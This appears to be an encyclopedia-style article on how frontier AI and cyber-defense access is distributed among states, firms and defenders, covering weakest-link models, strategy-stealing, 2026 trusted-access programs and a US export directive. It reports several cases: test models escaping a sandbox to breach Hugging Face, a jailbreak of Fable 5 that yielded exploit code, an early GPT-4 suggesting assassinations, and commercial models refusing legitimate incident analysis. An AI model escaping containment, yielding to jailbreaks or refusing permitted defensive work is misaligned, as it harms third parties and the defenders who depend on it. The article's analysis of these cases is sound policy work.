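# Unequal access to aligned AI among states, firms and defenders

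## Why it matters who gets help from aligned AI

Unequal access to aligned AI means that some states, companies and other organizations get more help than others from capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reliably do what their users want. Developers offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on different terms to different users, and governments sometimes restrict access further. This matters because many people who are hopeful about advanced AI expect good AI systems to help the world cope with the problems AI creates, and that hope depends on who receives the help. Most of the measured evidence comes from computer security, where developers rationed access in 2026. Claims about biology, government or diplomacy rest more on argument.

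### What the terms mean

Alignment has several definitions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines it as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Usually that is also what the user wants, since a company that sells a chatbot wants it to be useful, but the developer and the user want different things when the user asks for something harmful. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse dangerous requests. A tester of the earlier version, posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, received a suggestion to assassinate leading figures in the field, with names and reasons.

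Aligned AI assistance is help from an AI system that reliably pursues what its legitimate user wants, within limits that protect others. The limits are necessary because if the person or organization that a system serves wants to do harm, making the system more faithful to them makes matters worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem."

Access means being allowed and practically able to use a model. It does not include the ability to turn the model's output into protection. For example, a hospital may subscribe to a model that finds flaws in its software but have nobody free to install the repairs.

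The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it, and it probably differs from field to field. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, though attackers may adopt it sooner. Its author is much less sure that this will hold for biological weapons.

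### Many conditions, and the hope that one secures the rest

A good outcome from advanced AI seems to require several things. Developers have to solve alignment. Societies have to defend themselves against people who use AI to break into networks or make weapons. Governments have to remain competent and answerable to their citizens while technology changes quickly, and states have to cooperate well enough to avoid a war or a reckless race. Success at one does not obviously make up for failure at another.

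MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The problems they list include takeover by AI, takeover by the humans who control it, new weapons, disputes over resources in space and damage to society's ability to reason together. Speed is a large part of their worry. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* reaches a similar list by imagining how things might have gone badly, and guesses that the most likely bad ending is a combination of partial failures with no single cause.

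Conditions like these are surely not independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success at one challenge to go with success at others, because a society that uses AI to reason better should make fewer mistakes everywhere. The chance of meeting every condition should therefore be higher than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. If four conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding (a made-up figure), all four would hold only 41% of the time.

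The optimistic reply is that alignment is the only challenge people need to prepare for now, because aligned systems can secure everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this as an objection to their own paper. The argument is that if very advanced AI turns out badly misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges stop mattering, whereas if it turns out aligned, people can hand it the remaining problems.

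*AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes what such help could include, with the narrower aim of keeping AI itself under control. AI systems could run alignment research, find and fix software flaws, or even prove that important programs are secure. They could develop cheap diagnostic tests and better vaccines against engineered diseases. They could also act as negotiators and help design commitments that the other side can check. Carlsmith describes a capability feedback loop, in which capable AI speeds up the building of more capable AI, and a safety feedback loop, in which safe access to capable AI improves safety methods, risk assessment and the ability to hold back AI development, making it safe to use the next, stronger system. The plan is to keep the safety loop ahead of the capability loop, or to use it to restrain the capability loop.

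*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, adds tools to help rivals reach agreements: forecasting systems with a track record that both sides trust, software that negotiates over confidential information, and automated arms inspectors that would not leak what they see. Forethought also argues that having a remedy a few months sooner could matter a lot if it then arrives before the danger it addresses.

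MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reply for problems that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology, but reject it for problems that arrive early. Someone might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and the stronger AI that comes later would then belong to them. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers.

Apart from these objections about timing, the reply depends on a premise that its supporters can easily leave unstated, which is that the help reaches the actors whose failure would matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it an open question who will have access. It could be the heads of a few AI companies, influential groups within one country, or anyone who can download a model. The premise is fairly demanding on Carlsmith's view, because he expects the world's safety to improve through a very large number of separate actions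 by many agents, with no single action decisive, and those agents need the tools to act. In a reply to comments on *AI for AI safety*, he also points out that one actor may be adequately cautious while another is not. If one supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders with an excellent AI system and another cannot get one, the second supplier can still ship a dangerous order even though aligned AI exists.

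### How many actors have to succeed

How much this premise matters depends on the task. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced a way of sorting tasks in 1983, and Hal Varian, also an economist, applied it to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian uses the example of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, the city's defense is a matter of total effort. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, only the weakest link counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it needs just one good wall, which is the best-shot case.

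Containing a pandemic is close to a weakest-link task, because an outbreak that one country fails to control can spread again to the others. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot task, because one laboratory's success is enough, however many others fail. Funding a monitoring system is a total-effort task, because money from any source buys the same equipment. The usual problem with such funding is that everyone waits for someone else to pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety research may be underfunded for this reason and proposes an international project to pool contributions.

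A task often changes type partway through. One capable team can find and repair a flaw in a widely used program, but every organization that runs the program has to install the repair. Only one group needs to discover a reliable alignment method, but every developer of dangerous systems needs to use it. Pure cases are also rare. *Weak Links, Good Shots and Other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations in between. For example, good hospitals give a country partial protection from a neighbor's outbreak.

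Varian's model shows what happens when each actor decides for itself how hard to try. Actor *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works is *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest, depending on the type of task. Each actor therefore maximizes

*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ.

With total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest ride free. The best-shot case comes out the same way. In the weakest-link case nobody gains by trying harder than the least active member, so the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. (Worse outcomes, in which everyone does too little because everyone else does, are also stable. Varian takes the best stable outcome as the likely one.)

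We can model AI help as a reduction in *c*, the cost of effort. Suppose all actors value success equally, with *v* set to 1. In the weakest-link case, they settle where the extra reliability from one more unit of effort equals the highest cost in the group: *P*′(*x*) = max *c*ᵢ. If AI lowers costs for everyone except the actor with the highest cost, the system's reliability therefore stays the same. Varian also finds that differences in cost make weakest-link systems less reliable as members join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. If all members are identical, adding more does not change reliability.

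Unwillingness may be a smaller obstacle than expected. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which people contributed one after another, and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. People tend to do their part when everything visibly depends on it, which makes lack of means a more plausible reason for weakest-link failures, though it will not explain all of them. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* notes that software makers often escape the cost of the flaws they leave behind. In Varian's terms, they have a low *v*, which cheaper help does not raise.

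### An illustration with 100 actors

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 independent actors, such as AI developers or laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, could each cause a disaster. With good AI help, each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, so the chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If ten of them lack that help and each has a 3% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 get through safely falls to 0.999⁹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰, or about 67%.

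| Illustrative case | Chance that all 100 are safe for a year |
|---|---|
| All 100 have help (0.1% risk each) | 90% |
| Ten lack help (3% risk each) | 67% |
| Ten lack help, and the other 90 halve their risk to 0.05% | 70% |
| Ten lack help, and the other 90 never fail | 74% |

Giving the remaining ten actors ordinary help reduces the risk of disaster more than making the 90 helped actors perfect would. The gap also compounds. Over five years, the chance of no disaster is about 61% when everyone has help and about 14% when ten do not.

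In a best-shot task such as discovering a vaccine, by contrast, only one laboratory has to succeed, so it hardly matters if some go without help from aligned AI. If 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of discovering the vaccine this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If ten of them lose the AI's help and their chances fall to 0.1%, the figure drops only to 60%.

How well this example applies to real cases depends on its assumptions. The result comes mostly from the thirtyfold difference in risk between helped and unhelped actors, which is not based on any measurement. The example also assumes that failures are independent. If they tend to happen together, for instance because the actors all use the same software, the chance that nobody fails is higher than this multiplication gives for the same individual risks. A deliberate attacker lowers that chance by seeking out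 the ten weak actors. The example also treats every failure as a full disaster, but in practice others can often limit the damage.

### Spreading the help or containing the rest

People who take the weakest-link problem seriously have drawn two different conclusions. One is to spread the help as widely as is safe. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes this side, at least for computer security, and calls for putting at least as much effort into speeding up defenders as into blocking attackers. AI agents could give a small business or a charity the round-the-clock security staff that it cannot now afford. The essay accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks, and treats refusals to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to buy time. It objects to reserving the strongest systems for national security and AI research, because these are the most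 sensitive uses. If the technology is reliable enough for them, it argues, developers should also be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. This argument is persuasive about reliability but weaker about misuse, since a public model faces far more people looking for ways around its safeguards, as the essay partly concedes.

The other conclusion is that careless actors need to be contained. Some will be careless whatever anyone does, so the hope is that cautious developers and governments will together stay strong enough to stop them from deploying dangerous systems, or to limit the harm when they do. The cautious group has to stay ahead without moving so fast that it causes an accident itself. It might share safety methods widely while guarding the trained parameters of its models, agree not to race, and watch for large AI projects around the world. In an emergency it might use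 sanctions, sabotage or force. Guest and colleagues recommend several of the milder measures, including keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and limiting the number of actors who can deploy risky systems on their own authority.

If containment worked, it would turn a weakest-link condition into something closer to a best-shot one, because a single competent coalition could contain everyone else's failures. But everyone would then rely heavily on that coalition, including on its restraint in using power that nobody else could check.

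One gloomy argument for containment applies even if developers solve alignment, in the limited sense that each system obeys its owner. On this argument, the number of owners with AI that can improve itself keeps growing unless a coalition holds the others back. If a surprise attack by any of them would win, each has reason to fear the others and to strike early. At the 0.1% yearly risk per owner from the earlier illustration, the chance of a year without disaster is 99% with ten such owners and 37% with a thousand.

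A weakness of the argument is that it requires containment to be too hard at the start but easy later. If a first strike can win outright, an early leader could presumably have used the same advantage to stop the spread. A supporter of the argument can reply that containment was always possible but so dangerous that leaders kept putting it off. It is also doubtful that attack has such an advantage in most fields, though biology is the most likely exception.

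Much of the disagreement is about how withholding AI affects the actor who goes without it. If that actor could do no serious harm without the model, withholding it removes a necessary step toward the harm. This may be true of a would-be bioweapon maker who needs expert advice. But if the actor already has the dangerous means, or will soon get them elsewhere, withholding the model leaves the danger in place and only takes away the help. This is clearly the case for a hospital whose network gives attackers a way in, since it is exposed whether or not its staff can use a frontier model.

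### Strategy-stealing and the share of resources

There is also an argument for optimism even if some bad actors keep powerful AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The assumption is that whatever plan the unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an equivalent plan to gain a similar amount of influence, and decide later what to do with it. In the next step, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large and effective as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of the total.

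The conclusion is proportional, so how reassuring it is depends on a group's starting share. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. The assumption also requires that groups can carry out the strategies they copy, and Christiano considers a failure of alignment the most important way it could break. If people can build smart AI but cannot align it, building it helps only those who share the AI's goals.

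Lack of access has much the same effect as lack of alignment, because resources whose owners cannot use aligned AI effectively do not count toward the 99%. As another invented example, suppose that humans own 99% of everything, but people with aligned AI own only 5 of those 99 points. Suppose also that the other 94 points gradually pass to those who compete effectively, in proportion to what each started with. The unaligned AI then finishes with one sixth of the total, about 17%, instead of 1%. It would finish with even more if the people with aligned AI declined to take their neighbors' property. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* makes the related argument that good actors can tilt many contests toward defense if they have much more computing power than bad actors and use it wisely.

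Christiano lists several strategies that an opponent cannot copy. A faction with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority has no equivalent threat. An AI that does not need living humans can threaten its human opponents with a plague, which they cannot do in return. Christiano is not very worried about recklessness, because extinction looks much easier to cause deliberately than by accident, but he describes this as a fact about current technology that could change. One commenter objected that a hidden minority might eliminate the majority, so the argument assumes a particular offense-defense balance. A large share of resources is therefore reassuring in a contest over influence, where resources add up, but much less so against a disaster that any single actor can cause.

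Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If strategy-stealing does not work, Dai wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together. The first option amounts to containment by a single leader. The second requires governments to judge for themselves how dangerous a system is and whether others are keeping their promises, and a government without capable AI would have to rely on someone else's analysis for both.

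## How developers choose who may use their strongest models

The company that develops a frontier model usually decides who may use it. A new model typically goes to the company's own staff first, then sometimes to government testers, then to selected partners, and last to the public with extra safeguards. Developers are especially careful with computer security skills, because a model that can find and repair a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could use) can also help someone break in.

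### From a finished model to the public

While a model is in internal use, its developer sets the rules and no one else has access. Internal use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with loosened safety limits when the models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another American AI company, as Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*.

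Developers may give government institutes access next. In April 2026 OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to test its abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The access was not for defending government networks. A government without such an institute has to rely on what the testers choose to share.

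Selected partners usually get access through a trusted-access program, which gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. The developer checks who they are, what they protect and how well they guard their accounts. This stage excludes most organizations, including many with good reasons to want the model.

The public version of a restricted model may be the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted users, share one underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Public users lose much more in security. Anthropic's public models can review code and patch known problems, but their safeguards block most cyber work, as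 Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

### Differential access

Differential access means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more than attackers. The idea took its present form in June 2025, before any of the programs below existed. A developer that thinks only about misuse restricts a capability according to how much harm it could do. Under differential access, the developer also considers which defenders could use the capability safely and what happens to them without it. Attackers may get something similar anyway by stealing a model, building one, or using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If defenders have nothing comparable by then, the restriction has made them less safe.

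The developer has three broad approaches to choose from, and they shade into each other:

- Promote access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly, and may add early access or subsidies for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them.
- Manage access suits the middle range. The developer verifies users, gives different users different capabilities and watches what they do. This takes a lot of administration, and it can slow adoption.
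- Deny by default suits the most dangerous capabilities. Only a few closely vetted defenders get in, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

To choose who may use a model, a developer first estimates what the model can do, including what others could build on top of it. The developer then decides what it wants to protect and rates possible recipients on criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them, and maturity, meaning how well they can use a powerful tool without losing control of it.

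Three types of defender deserve priority. Keystone defenders, such as the maker of a widely used operating system, are critical and have mature security. Low-maturity critical actors, such as a small water utility, matter just as much but have little security expertise. Force multipliers are less critical themselves, but their work protects many others. For example, an independent researcher may find flaws in code that thousands of companies use.

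Stronger models normally call for more mature users, so a small water utility gets access last, even though its failure could hurt a whole town. A government or developer could help the utility without giving it access, by using a very capable model to run simulated attacks on the utility's network and then sending it a list of the weaknesses found.

### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to a wider program

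Anthropic began close to the "deny by default" end. On April 7, 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

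Nearly all the launch partners were keystone defenders. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each new member also had to meet security requirements first. A regional hospital would fall far short of the 100-million criterion, though it might benefit when its software suppliers repaired their products.

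In that June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level security skills to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement because Fable 5 blocked sensitive security work instead of trying to sort good uses from bad ones. StateScoop reported that a separate Anthropic scheme gave state and local governments credits, but only for public models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

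In August Anthropic tried an intermediate form of access. Through a product called Claude Security, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned but could not ask it for an attack. Anthropic reasoned that the greatest danger comes from people who can steer the model directly, and that the danger is much lower if they receive only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects.

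On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams. The resulting Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and the existing Glasswing members moved into the top one, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The rules are public in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
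- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems. Only organizations can apply, with at most 75 users each. They must run background checks on staff, control the devices those staff use, and prove that they have a real security program. The target is two weeks, though heavy demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Each organization gets at most 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

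All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November and which is better at finding bugs and escapes from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). It costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third as much as the April model. On November 30, Anthropic opened it to verified US public-sector security teams through a government section of Amazon's cloud, where they can use it on data covered by US arms-export rules (Anthropic, 2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*).

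An independent researcher can therefore now use a better model than the one only about 50 organizations could use in April. But approval covers only an organization's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients, which matters to small organizations that hire outsiders for their security. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

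### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Glasswing, and opened it to a wider group. The program included identity checks for individuals, an invitation-only route to more permissive models and $10 million in credits. A request to find vulnerabilities in software may come from its owner or from a thief, so a filter that checks only the request will refuse some honest people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposes to solve this by establishing who is asking.

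A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding its own access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to those in the highest tiers. The first grants went to four specialist security firms, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Of the 17 organizations OpenAI named as early participants, five were also Glasswing launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks), and eight were banks or other financial companies. When developers independently select for importance and proven competence, they tend to choose the same large firms.

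The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on several general models, and individuals can apply if they have a paid plan and a physical security key. Daybreak Red adds authorized attack testing and specialized security models, and only organizations can apply. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), requires an additional approval. Blue members can use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, but with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI publishes these rules on its help pages, where it also warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

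In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidized access for defenders with little money. Water systems, grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders working without enterprise*, so a utility could not use it to hire an engineer, as it could with a grant.

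Google launched its Fairwind Program on September 2, 2026, with more than 650 partners. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model that Google describes as much cheaper to run than a large frontier model, and CodeMender, an agent that writes and checks code repairs. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms, according to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google runs background checks on applicants, and partners may give access only to their internal security teams. Organizations apply through a Google Cloud account team and must become customers if they aren't already, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Other Cloud customers can use CodeMender with public models.

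| Late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Strongest security model | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber | Gemini for cyber |
| Can an individual get that model? | Yes, for defensive work | Not through the normal process | No, organizations only |
| Use on behalf of clients | With separate approval | Through a partner program | Partners may not share or resell access |

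### Rules about countries and owners

Before vetting applicants, developers exclude some because of where they are. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, which cut off Chinese developers who had still been able to use the API.

A company can easily avoid a rule based on location by opening a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that company operates. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent, for example, cannot use Claude. Anthropic argued that the parent's government could force such companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use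 Claude's answers to train competing models.

These rules treat a Russian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence agency. But they are easy to apply, and a developer has few ways to check what a customer in Moscow is doing. Excluded organizations still get some indirect benefit, because a repair to open-source software is available to everyone who runs it.

Among permitted countries, the United States and its allies tend to come first. OpenAI's $1 billion started with American organizations, with partner countries to follow. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company's work with NATO, the Western military alliance, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. The US government also helps vet access to Anthropic's top tier. These priorities don't bar a utility in Kenya, for example, from the ordinary tiers, but it may well wait longer for subsidies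 and hands-on help.

### Narrow or wide release

The case for a narrow release is that it gives defenders a head start. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers won't be able to use flaws that defenders have repaired by then. The first users should therefore be the organizations whose repairs protect the most people, provided they can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them.

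Approving more organizations also raises the chance that an attacker gets in, since one stolen account or dishonest employee is enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approved organization has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 18% with 200 organizations and over 99% with 5,000. This calculation makes wide access look worse than it is, because a developer that monitors its users can cut off a stolen account, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the model.

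Supporters of wide release reply that defenders are numerous and nobody knows in advance which of them an attacker will choose. Anthropic agrees that they are numerous, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, whereas Glasswing had about 200 members, or at most 0.1% of them. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It preferred objective checks that could eventually run automatically.

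Safeguards on public models also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered after the July break-in. Its security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of attack commands, and the commercial models the team tried refused to process it. The team turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days. Ondrejka cites the case to argue that defenders should have wider access, and discloses a commercial interest as technology chief of a company that sells AI planning software to military commands.

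I̶t̶ is a good example of the harm that refusals can do, but it supports quick verification more than unrestricted release.

A trusted-access program could have given Hugging Face the permission it needed for one kind of work. But organizations have to get that permission before an emergency, since even a two-day review is too slow during a break-in. Many small organizations will not think of applying until they need the permission.

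Those who favor narrow release also argue that most defenders need the model's results, not the model itself. A scanning service can reach thousands of organizations without letting any of them request an attack. In October, for example, Anthropic began offering open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Scanning works well for finding and repairing flaws in code. It would probably have helped Hugging Face less, because investigators of a live attack don't know beforehand what they will need to ask.

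Supporters of wide release argue that identity checks and monitoring can contain the risk of misuse, and that attackers have other tools in any case. Ondrejka concedes that verification does not remove the danger, because an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials. In April, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its current general models, but limited the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users.

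The two companies' policies have since moved closer together and, in one respect, switched. Anthropic first limited access to about 50 organizations but now lets verified individuals use its strongest security model for defensive work, while OpenAI normally reserves its own for approved organizations. The disagreement is now mostly about how long a head start should last. A narrow release is easiest to justify in the first months, when few others have a comparable model and a small number of software makers can repair flaws that affect almost everyone. Excluding defenders does little to improve security once attackers can get similar tools elsewhere.

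## How governments control access to models made on their soil

A government can decide who may use an AI model made on its soil, even if it does not own the model or hold a copy. It can give an order to the developer, whose offices and staff are within reach of its courts. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the order can take effect within hours, because the developer only has to stop answering requests. States that host frontier developers (producer states, in practice the United States and China) therefore have a power that states relying on models made elsewhere (dependent states) lack.

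The US government first used export controls in this way in June 2026, against Anthropic. It has since influenced other releases, mostly through requests to developers.

### The June 12 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

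It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company, privately and without public consultation, that it immediately needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China.

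This letter was much broader, requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In export law, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and includes companies incorporated abroad. The letter therefore applied to a French engineer working for Anthropic in California as well as to a customer in France.

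Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Opus 4.8 remained available. Checking would have been hard even with good records of account holders, because many companies build a model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the controls could cover requests from internal tools and automated agents whenever a foreign employee initiated them.

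The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave flaw, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's account that a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

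Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If that is right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from the trick. The government may still have had reason to fear that this way around the safeguards would lead to a worse one. Unauthorized people had also reportedly gained access to restricted models, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* gives as a second reason for the White House's change of course.

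On June 26, a second letter from Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the problem. Commerce lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
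| June 9 to 12 | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | At first, only approved US organizations |

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

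### Is using a model an export?

Export law was an awkward tool for this because Fable 5's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the company's servers. Customers send questions over the internet and receive only answers.

Commerce cited two provisions. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, from the department's own regulations, lets it require a license when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An obvious objection to using the second is that the directive also covered Canadians, Germans and everyone else. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground.

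US export controls may not cover giving someone access to a model, because that may not count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only when there is a "release," and the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

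The government could reply in two ways. The first is that access can leak the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

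The other reply is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. But most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with attacks, so a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if the filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

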